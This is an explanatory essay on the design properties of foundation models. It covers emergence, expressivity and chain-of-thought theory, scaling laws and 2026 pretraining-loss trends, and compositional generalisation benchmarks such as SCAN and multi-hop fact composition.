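A tester who has only GPT-3's finished weights can measure how well the model adds four-digit numbers. Testing whether this ability depends on scale also requires smaller models built in the same way. Versions saved earlier in GPT-3's training might work instead, since Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss perform alike. Usually only the developer has the smaller models or the earlier versions. If a company trained a single model and deleted the earlier versions, nobody could determine whether its abilities were emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, although anyone with access could still adapt it to many tasks.

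Whether an ability counts as emergent could also change without any change to the model. Once LLaMA-13B did better than GPT-3 on MMLU, answering those questions no longer required a model of GPT-3's size. Comparing models only within the same family would avoid this problem, but the result would then depend on which smaller versions the developer happened to train.

If a foundation model had to have an ability that nobody predicted, a developer could disqualify its own model by using Snell and colleagues' method to forecast every new ability. Induced behaviour avoids such problems because it is a property of the trained model itself, but every trained model has it. None of the three meanings is therefore a useful criterion for deciding whether a particular model is a foundation model.

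Finding no emergent abilities in a test is even less informative, because there are several possible causes. Every model in the family may already have been able to do the tasks, with the larger ones doing them better. Or none could do them yet, as with GPT-3 on Word in Context, or could do them only after fine-tuning. The tester may also have used a score that gives partial credit, or tested too few sizes to locate a threshold. In any of these cases, a model could still learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks. Uuk and colleagues similarly warned against using a lack of emergence to rule out a system as general-purpose.

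A safety evaluator needs different follow-up tests for these explanations. If a model scores at chance on a dangerous task when prompted, the evaluator can fine-tune it on a few hundred examples and test it again. If the score then rises above chance, someone else with access to the weights could also bring out the ability, and a somewhat stronger model might have it without fine-tuning.

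## Expressivity and scalability: what a model can represent and what scale adds

Only two of the Stanford report's five design properties, expressivity and scalability, could have been requirements for the models of 2021. Expressivity is the range of functions or data distributions that a model can represent. A function is any rule that assigns an output to each input, such as a French translation to each English sentence.

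### What a network can represent and what training finds

A model of the form y = ax + b can only represent straight lines. If the data follow a curve, no amount of training will help. A more flexible model could represent the curve, but training might still settle on the wrong one. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models*, treat these as separate sources of error. Let R(f) be a function's average error on new data, f\* the best possible function, f_H the best one the network could represent with any weights, and f_z the one that training finds. Then

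R(f_z) − R(f\*) = [R(f_z) − R(f_H)] + [R(f_H) − R(f\*)]

The last bracket is the approximation error, the only part that measures expressivity. Suppose the best possible error is 2%, the best the network could achieve is 3%, and the trained network's error is 10%. Of the eight percentage points above the best possible error, limited expressivity accounts for one, and limited data and imperfect training account for seven. A tester who sees only the 10% cannot work out these shares.

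### Universal approximation

In *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?* (2020), Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved that for any continuous function from sequences to sequences, and any margin of error above zero, there is a transformer whose average error is within that margin. A function is continuous if a small enough change in its input makes only a small change in its output. The result concerns what transformers can represent, leaving aside whether training would find the right one.

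The theorem assumes that all sequences have the same length and that the inputs come from a bounded range. The network also has to receive information about each token's position, and its designer must be free to add as many layers as necessary. The proof builds the network in three stages:

1. Divide the possible inputs into small cells, and treat all inputs in a cell as identical.
2. Use attention layers to give each token a number that identifies both the token and the sequence around it. The word "bank" would get different numbers in different sentences.
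3. Use further layers to turn each number into the required output.

The resulting transformer is essentially a giant lookup table. If a sequence has ten tokens, each a single number between 0 and 1, and the cells are 0.1 wide, there are 10¹⁰ cells. The number of layers in this construction grows in proportion to the number of cells, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers. The theorem rules out a fixed limit on what transformers in general can represent, but it implies very little about what GPT-3 can represent.

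Universal approximation is also not unique to transformers. By 1989, mathematicians had proved similar theorems for networks with a single hidden layer, so requiring universal approximation would admit designs decades older than the first foundation model.

### How written-out steps extend a fixed network

A trained transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits what it can compute. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) proves that fixed-depth circuits can simulate a transformer if it answers immediately after reading the input and the precision of its internal numbers grows only logarithmically with the input's length. Such a circuit can perform many operations in parallel, but the number of sequential steps stays the same however long the input is.

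Some problems seem to need more stages as they get longer. One example is deciding whether five cups in a row are back in their original order after someone swaps pairs of them n times. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹) is true, no fixed-depth transformer of this kind can answer correctly for every n.

The difficulty disappears if the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap. Each step then requires only the last order and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), where the number of written steps depends on the input length n:

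| Written steps | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only what fixed-depth circuits can do |
| In proportion to log n | Slightly more |
| In proportion to n | Any task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume a slightly more general version of the usual normalisation step, which rescales the numbers inside the network. All the results are about what some choice of weights could do. They do not show that training would find those weights.

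A model's expressivity depends on how people use it. The same weights can compute more when the model writes out its working than when it has to answer with a single token. A statement about what a model can represent therefore has to specify how much the model may write.

### What prompting and fine-tuning can reach in theory

*Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, ICLR 2025) proves that prompting is Turing-complete: there is a single transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. The prompt encodes a program, which the transformer interprets one instruction at a time, writing down intermediate results as it goes.

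The proof assumes that the model can write as many steps as the program needs and attend to everything it has written. The model's numerical precision must also grow with the logarithm of the length of the input and the computation. If a program takes t steps on a standard Turing machine, the number of steps the model must write is at most proportional to t log t.

Qiu and colleagues chose their transformer's weights by hand, so it learned nothing from data. It can perform any computable task without a change to its weights, which makes it as expressive as any computer. But it does not meet the Stanford definition, because it was not trained on broad data. The user also has to know how to program the solution to a task before writing the prompt.

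Yang Yuan's *On the Power of Foundation Models* (2023) uses category theory, the mathematics of objects and the relations between them, to reach a more restrictive conclusion about prompting. It assumes unlimited data, computing power and model size, along with perfect training, so the model makes no errors on its pretraining task. The remaining limits come from the choice of pretraining task, which determines the relations between objects that the model learns.

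Under these assumptions, a prompt can solve a task if and only if the task is "representable", meaning that there is an object X such that any input's relations to X determine the answer for that input. The prompt supplies X. Suppose a model learned only to recognise how far a photograph is rotated. It would relate each photograph only to rotated copies of itself. No object's relations would separate all cats from all dogs, so no prompt of this kind could make the model sort them.

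Fine-tuning does not have this limit. Yang Yuan proved that an ideal model, fine-tuned with enough resources, can solve any task defined on the pretraining category that respects the relations in that category. The model still cannot distinguish objects that have all the same relations. The result also sets no upper bound on the resources needed, so fine-tuning might take as many labelled examples as training from scratch.

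The two theorems about prompting seem to conflict because they concern different models. Qiu and colleagues chose the weights that make prompting as powerful as possible and let the model generate intermediate steps. Yang Yuan asked what prompting can achieve with a model that has perfectly learned one particular pretraining task. Yuan's question is closer to what a developer wants to know, but its assumptions are much less realistic, since no real model has zero error on its pretraining task.

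### Random transformers

Expressivity covers every possible setting of the weights, so GPT-3 has the same expressivity before and after training. A transformer can do something useful even if its internal layers are never trained. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas gave transformers random weights and froze the internal layers. They trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, and the output layer, which turns the network's results back into tokens.

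Sufficiently wide networks of this kind learned to add numbers, check whether brackets were balanced, and recall the value paired with a given key earlier in the input. Training had changed only how information entered and left the internal layers, so those layers must already have been able to do these tasks. The networks could also produce some fluent text, but they were much worse at modelling language than fully trained networks of the same size.

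Zhong and Andreas trained the outer layers separately for each task, so the random core served as a shared base for several tasks even though it had not been trained on any data. This is another reason to compare a pretrained core with a random one, as Roy and colleagues did with GEODE, before crediting pretraining for a model's success.

An expressivity test can still exclude a few models. Word vectors assign the same list of numbers to "bank" in every sentence, so on their own they cannot distinguish a river bank from a savings bank, however much text they are trained on. But almost any modern network passes the test, including one that only filters spam.

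### The No Free Lunch theorem

A very expressive network can represent many functions that all agree with its training data, so it needs some basis for choosing between them. The Stanford report invokes the No Free Lunch theorem, associated with David Wolpert, in discussing how general a network design should be. The theorem states that if every possible function is equally likely, all methods of learning from examples have the same average error on inputs they have not seen.

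Suppose there are eight inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and a learner has seen the answers to six. The remaining two answers could be yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes or no–no. If these four cases are equally likely, any prediction gets both answers right in one case, one right in two, and neither right in one. Every method, including random guessing, therefore averages one correct answer out of two.

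Bommasani and colleagues describe a trade-off between specialised and general designs. A convolutional network has a built-in assumption that nearby pixels are related. This helps it learn from fewer photographs but doesn't help with a table whose columns are in random order. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions, so they suit more kinds of data but usually need more training data.

The theorem supports this trade-off less than it may seem to, because its assumption does not hold for the tasks people care about. Most possible functions have no pattern, so a learner that knew one email was spam could infer nothing about an almost identical email. Real tasks share regularities, so one method can do better than another on all of them without contradicting the theorem. The theorem does rule out a model that is better than guessing on average over every conceivable task. A claim that a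 model suits "any task" therefore needs a stated range of tasks, as McDermott and colleagues concluded for other reasons.

### Training larger models efficiently

A design is scalable in one sense if engineers can train larger versions without training becoming unstable or impossibly slow, and in another sense if the larger versions are better. A design can be scalable in one sense but not the other.

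Transformers became popular partly because their training can be divided among thousands of processors. A transformer processes all the tokens in a training passage together, whereas older recurrent networks must finish one token before starting the next. Long passages are harder for transformers because standard attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a passage roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this in HyenaDNA by replacing attention with long filters, and some versions accept up to a million letters of DNA at once. HyenaDNA therefore scales well in sequence length, although it has few weights.

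Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the contributions of better models and better data. They trained small models on different combinations of publicly known training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave the same improvement as multiplying the computing power by 12.0, and better models the same as multiplying it by 3.7.

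Patel and Han argue that the main benefit of work on models was to make larger training runs possible, for instance by keeping the calculations stable and reducing memory use. A comparison at a fixed, small budget cannot measure that benefit. They also suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones, which have more room for material of mixed quality.

Some methods improve efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example about mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The method might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. An engineer who tested it only at the smaller scale might reject a very scalable design.

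### A formula for the benefit of scale

The second sense of scalability requires evidence that models keep improving. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues provided some for language models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which they trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results as

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

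E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Some loss is unavoidable because no one can be certain of the next word after a phrase like "She named the cat". A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and corresponds roughly to Fu and colleagues' approximation error. B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these extra losses shrink as the model and the data grow.

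The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, they give

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.34 + 410.7/(3 × 10¹¹)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00

The data term is about four times the size term, which suggests that GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it learned from. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3. With the same compute, a model with 70 billion parameters could be trained on 750 billion tokens, and its predicted loss is lower, at 1.97. These predictions apply to Hoffmann and colleagues' own text and tokens, so they are not estimates of the loss that OpenAI measured.

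In 2024, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered most of the original paper's data from one of its charts and refitted the formula. Their *Chinchilla Scaling* reports E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. They also found that the original margins of error were implausibly narrow, as Shu and colleagues summarise it. Margins that small would have required more than 600,000 training runs.

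| Model and coefficients | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens, original | 1.69 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 70 billion parameters, 750 billion tokens, original | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 1.97 |
| 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens, re-estimated | 1.82 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 2.01 |
| 70 billion parameters, 750 billion tokens, re-estimated | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 1.99 |

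Both sets of coefficients predict a lower loss for the smaller model, and their predictions of total loss are close. But they differ in how much room for improvement they leave. Under the original coefficients, the GPT-3-sized model's loss could fall by 0.31 before reaching the floor, compared with 0.19 under the re-estimated ones.

Theory gives some support for the equation's general form, though the coefficients for real models still have to be estimated from experiments. In their limit theory, Shu and colleagues divide a finite model's error into parts due to its size, its data and the length of its training. Under their assumptions, the upper bounds on the size and data parts shrink as power laws, like the last two terms of the equation, while the bound on the training part shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

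### Why one model cannot show a trend

The table also shows why nobody can establish scalability from one finished model. A loss of 2.00 for the GPT-3-sized model would fit both sets of coefficients almost equally well. Yet doubling its training data would lower the loss by about 0.044 according to the original values and only 0.030 according to the re-estimate. The formula has five unknowns, so even with perfect measurements a tester would need at least five different training runs to find them, and many more in practice.

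Saved versions from a single run can show whether the model improved as it trained on more text, but N is the same in all of them. To claim that a design is scalable, a developer has to train a family of models, and an outsider can check the claim only if the developer publishes the results or releases the smaller versions.

A trend in one family of models is also limited evidence about another. Language models follow the formula over a wide range, but a developer of weather models would have to train several to find out whether they follow a similar trend.

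### Lower loss without better results

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most of those tokens are irrelevant to any given task. A model could lower its loss by predicting legal boilerplate better without improving at arithmetic.

Loss can improve on a question while accuracy gets worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 30%, and the other three options 25%, 22.5% and 22.5%, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives the right answer 40% but one wrong answer 45%, so it chooses incorrectly, even though the loss on the right answer has fallen from 1.20 to 0.92.

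In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed existing experiments and found a predictable, roughly linear relationship between loss and downstream task results in only 39% of cases. In the others, results could improve irregularly, stay flat or get worse as loss fell. Abilities that seem to appear suddenly also make results harder to predict. Seemingly minor changes to an experiment, such as measuring loss on different text, could change the relationship completely.

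Lower loss can still indicate better downstream performance, even when the relationship between them is too irregular for precise forecasts. But the Stanford definition is about downstream tasks, so a smooth loss curve is not enough to show that a larger model is a better base for them.

### The acceleration in 2026

For years, the largest developers kept their loss figures secret. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published some in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he argued that developers should use loss to compare their models and set common safety standards. His measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −log P used above. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks, though it has tracked apparent real-world performance surprisingly well.

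*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. The log-perplexities cannot be compared with the much higher losses in the worked example, because OpenAI measured them on its own computer code.

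Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data give the loss of 13 base models on the same set of code, which OpenAI had kept out of training. When two straight lines are fitted to the data, loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

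Steady growth would not produce this under the formula. If size and data increase by the same factors every year, the last two terms shrink by fixed proportions, so loss falls by less each year. Something else must have changed, such as the pace of growth, the quality of the data or the training methods.

One explanation for the fast decline is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that the company had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It could then have applied two years of accumulated research to much larger runs in quick succession. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. This fits the explanation. If OpenAI was catching up, the fast decline may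 not last.

Mowshowitz also mentions possible problems with the measurements. The set of held-out code is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A 1,000-token passage with a total loss of 900 has an average loss of 0.90 per token. Dividing the same passage into 900 longer tokens raises the average to 1.00, although the model predicts the passage equally well. If uncorrected, such a change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and exaggerated the contrast with 2026.

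More basically, the chart is weak evidence of scalability because its horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from scale. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so compute may have played a smaller part than many people assumed.

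#### What the loss leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with the company's own curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

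| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models' scores differ by 22 points, though their losses are almost the same. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3. In Kaplan's view, loss indicates roughly the minimum a model can do but sets no maximum.

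Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems suggest one reason why OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026 while capability scores did not. Models such as o3 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which lets a network with a fixed number of layers solve problems it could not solve in one pass. OpenAI measures the loss of its base models on its own code without such reasoning, so the measurement leaves out any ability that depends on it. Researchers at METR have proposed a related hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

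In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the gap for models whose weights are public. Ivanov predicted the capability scores of 19 reasoning models, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, from their release dates and the loss of their base models. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that improvement did not depend on lower loss. The estimate barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of code, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's choice of code distorts the general picture. However, the estimate is based on few models, and release date stands in for everything that changed over 18 months, including better fine-tuning.

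The result of a scalability test can therefore depend on which stage of training is tested. A developer's base models could improve steadily with scale while its finished assistants improve mostly for other reasons.

### Whether a foundation model has to be large

Requiring scalability would not exclude small models, because scalability describes a design rather than a particular model. A design that scales well can be used to build small models as well as large ones. Some definitions do mention size more directly, such as the Stanford glossary entry, which includes the phrase "billions of parameters".

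Several models called foundation models are far smaller than GPT-3. HyenaDNA has 1.6 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many. The original TabPFN has about 26 million, yet it can perform a new prediction task from the rows in its input. The largest version of the Nucleotide Transformer has 2.5 billion parameters, more than 1,500 times as many as HyenaDNA, but HyenaDNA did better on most of the datasets that Nguyen and colleagues used.

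The loss formula helps explain why the useful size varies widely between fields. DNA has only four letters, so a model that guesses at random has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. If the surrounding letters give little information about the next one, E is not far below that figure, and even an enormous model can improve little on random guessing. Text has tens of thousands of possible tokens and many clues to the next one, so a larger model has much more to learn. A minimum of a billion parameters might therefore be sensible for language but serve no purpose for genomes.

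A model's size limits how much information it can store. At two bytes per weight, HyenaDNA's weights take up 3.2 megabytes and GPT-3's take up 350 gigabytes. No training method could make a 3.2-megabyte network store the contents of a large encyclopedia, so a model must be fairly large to answer general-knowledge questions without looking anything up. A model that predicts columns in a table doesn't need that capacity, because the user supplies the relevant facts.

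Better methods also reduce the size needed for a given level of performance. On Burden and colleagues' measure of generality, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters scored higher than a Llama model with 405 billion. Patel and Han's results suggest that the two gains they measured multiply. If so, a model trained with 2025 methods and data could match a 2019 model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP while using about one forty-fourth of the compute. A fixed minimum for size or compute would therefore require a higher level of ability every few years. A minimum of 10¹⁹ FLOP set in 2019 would exclude a 2025 model trained with 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, even if it beat a qualifying 2019 model on every benchmark.

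## Compositionality: recombining known parts in new ways

Anyone who understands "The nurse thanked the pilot" can also understand "The pilot thanked the nurse", even if they have never encountered it. The words are the same, and their order determines who thanked whom. Understanding a whole from its parts and the rules that combine them is called compositionality. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that it may be the key to handling combinations absent from a model's training data.

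They describe four places where an AI system can be compositional:

- The model: the network consists of separate modules with defined connections between them.
- The computation: specialised parts of the network handle different inputs, or the network solves a problem in explicit steps.
- The training and data: developers divide a dataset, train a separate model on each part and combine the models' outputs.
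- The representation: the network's internal activity has distinct elements for things and for the relations between them, such as the nurse, the pilot and the thanking.

Schneider deliberately uses a narrower meaning, "model modularity", which covers only the first of these. An engineer can check for modules by reading a network's design, whereas finding a compositional representation requires experiments on the trained network. But the property was attractive because of compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of parts that were each seen in training, and the narrower meaning leaves this out.

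### Modules are neither necessary nor sufficient

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested ordinary networks with no built-in modules. They created families of artificial tasks, each combining a few components from a fixed set. Choosing three of 16 components, for example, gives 560 combinations, and varying the strength of each gives many more. They trained the networks on some combinations and tested them on others.

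With enough training tasks and large enough networks, predictions for unseen combinations were almost perfect (R² between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect). This held whether the network received a list of components, an instruction in words or a few examples of the task. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

A modular network can still fail to generalise if its training data leave out certain combinations. Suppose components A, B and C appear only with one another, and so do D, E and F. Several rules for combining A with D would then fit the training data equally well. Redhardt and colleagues prove that no network can be guaranteed to generalise from such data, and earlier work had shown this for networks whose modular structure matches that of the tasks. Modules can still greatly reduce the amount of training data needed. According to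 *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), they help when the network's division into modules matches the structure of the task.

Increasing model size alone may not help either. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study of pretrained models that translated sentences into a formal language. Fine-tuning larger models generally did not improve performance on new combinations, and sometimes reduced it. For images, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that the variety of combinations in the training data mattered more than the amount of data. For example, a few photographs of green cars and red doors may help a network learn about blue cars more than a million additional photographs of red cars and blue doors.

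### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic case against neural networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Connectionism is the view that the mind works like a neural network. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human thought is systematic. In the usual example, which *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) repeats, anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John".
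2. These abilities come together too reliably for this to be a coincidence, so a theory of the mind should explain why.
3. Symbols and rules explain it. If the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts with the same rule, the ability to form one brings the ability to form the other.
4. A network consists of units and connections of different strengths. Someone could build one that represents "John loves Mary" but cannot represent "Mary loves John".
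5. Being a network therefore does not explain systematicity. If a particular network is systematic because it implements symbols and rules, then the symbols and rules provide the explanation.

Some connectionists replied to the fourth step by showing how a pattern of activity across many units can encode who loves whom. Others questioned the first step, since people often depart from ideal compositional behaviour. Early experiments gave mixed results. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) mentions one study in which networks did not always generalise to new pairs of items, and two in which networks could behave systematically when modelling language.

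Experiments can refute the claim that networks cannot behave systematically, but a successful network does not show why the abilities come together. Redhardt and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Memorising every combination requires a network that grows exponentially, while they prove that a general solution to their main family of tasks needs neurons only in proportion to the number of components. If training favours simpler solutions, a network would tend to acquire all the combinations at once. They have not proved that training finds the general solution, although it often did in their experiments.

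### Five tests of composition

A model can be compositional in one respect and not in another. Hupkes and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, distinguish five tests:

- Systematicity: can the model combine known parts in new ways?
- Productivity: can it handle longer inputs than those in its training data?
- Substitutivity: does its answer stay the same when a synonym replaces a word?
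- Localism: does it work out the meaning of a phrase from the phrase itself, or does the rest of the sentence affect the result? In 8 − (2 + 3), a local process always turns the bracket into 5.
- Overgeneralisation: does it apply rules even to exceptions? A child who says "goed" instead of "went" has made a mistake, but the mistake is evidence that the child has learned a rule.

### SCAN and learning to compose

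*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) describes an experiment based on Fodor's argument. Its dataset, SCAN, pairs 20,910 commands, built from 13 words, with the correct sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means LTURN JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, then the leading design for machine translation, and tested them on commands left out of the training data.

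| Commands in the test | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

On the random test alone, the networks would have appeared to have mastered the commands. The last two rows probably differ because the networks had seen the action LTURN in many sequences, including those for commands such as "walk left", but had seen JUMP only for the command "jump".

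This test may seem unfair, since nothing in the training data showed that "jump" behaves like "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump". Accuracy on the others rose to 38.3% with eight examples and 88.4% with 32, but someone who knew the rules would hardly need so many. Even the network that did well on "turn left" made strange errors, such as handling "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left".

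SCAN is a small artificial language, and *Jump to better conclusions* disputes whether it necessarily tests strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni found a similar weakness in a translation network. After 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" with its French translation, the network correctly translated only one of eight other sentences containing the invented word. It had seen "tired" in 80 different constructions, and it translated all eight sentences correctly when "tired" replaced "daxy".

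One remedy they proposed was to train a network in many environments with similar rules, so that it would learn to look for rules. They developed this idea in a 2023 paper on meta-learning for compositionality. In each training episode, the network sees a few examples from a new miniature language and has to interpret new combinations in it. The words change meaning between episodes, so memorising them doesn't help. This gives the network practice in composing without building symbols into its design. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) objects that such methods still train the network to get individual tokens right, and proposes rewarding it for getting the whole answer right.

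### Multiplication, puzzles and compounding errors

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested large language models on three kinds of multi-step problem: multiplying long numbers, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest total without choosing two neighbours. In the list 3, 5, 4, for example, the best choice is 3 and 4. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and accuracy on all three kinds of problem fell towards zero as the problems grew.

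Lack of practice does not fully explain these failures. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. The model became almost perfect on new questions of the same sizes but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included step-by-step working. Two much longer training runs, which cost $90,000 in total, did not help.

They concluded that the models mostly matched pieces of a calculation to pieces seen in training. Those pieces had appeared more often in the training data when the model's answer was right than when it was wrong. When the model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working, so the model cannot have reached them simply by following its written steps. This evidence is suggestive, but the correlation with frequency could also arise if practice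 makes a general method more reliable.

They also argued that errors must compound over many steps. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps and can't recover from mistakes, it completes 100 steps correctly 37% of the time, and 196 steps 14% of the time. But the argument does not show that the error rate has a minimum, and repeating steps can reduce it. If the model does each step three times and takes the majority answer, the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.03%, provided the errors are independent, and the chance of completing 196 steps correctly rises to 94%.

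*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) uses a method of this kind. A language model worked through MD5, a procedure that turns any file into a short code, in 196 tool calls that depended on one another. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by repeating individual operations and comparing the results. Long chains of steps are therefore possible in practice, but they require extra computation.

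GPT-4's result on three-digit numbers is also out of date. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve more than 90% of such problems without writing any steps. The leading models still cannot do five-digit multiplication unless they write out the steps.

### Joining two facts

Models can know two facts and still fail to combine them. A model may know that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that he was born in 1971, yet give the wrong year when asked for the birth year of the book's author. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured this "compositionality gap" as the share of cases in which a model gets both steps right separately but the combined question wrong.

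| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 31% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement slowed with size. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better than comparable models that do not. Their training may also help. Kong, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, argue that fine-tuning on worked solutions supplies the parts of a reasoning process, and that reinforcement learning then separates those parts so that the model can recombine them.

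Some newer models can combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps. A LessWrong post, *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop latent no cot*, gives the example "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4.

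A test of answers alone cannot establish that a model's computation is compositional. When a small Llama model gave the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, Khandelwal and Pavlick could usually detect the English opposite in the network's middle layers. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they usually found no trace of the director, so the model seemed to go straight from the film to the year. Accuracy was only weakly related to whether the middle step was detectable.

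### Solvable tasks that fail together

Reasoning models have a different weakness, which is that they become less accurate when a prompt contains several tasks. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several in one prompt. With ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about seven percentage points. Some smaller models lost much more.

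The problem seems to be that models reason less about each question when a prompt contains more of them. The prompts were not too long for the models. In the open models, whose reasoning the researchers could measure, the amount per question shrank roughly in proportion to kᵐ, where k is the number of questions and m was typically about −0.54. With ten questions, each gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Models can still answer easy questions with less reasoning, but they start to fail on those that need long reasoning.

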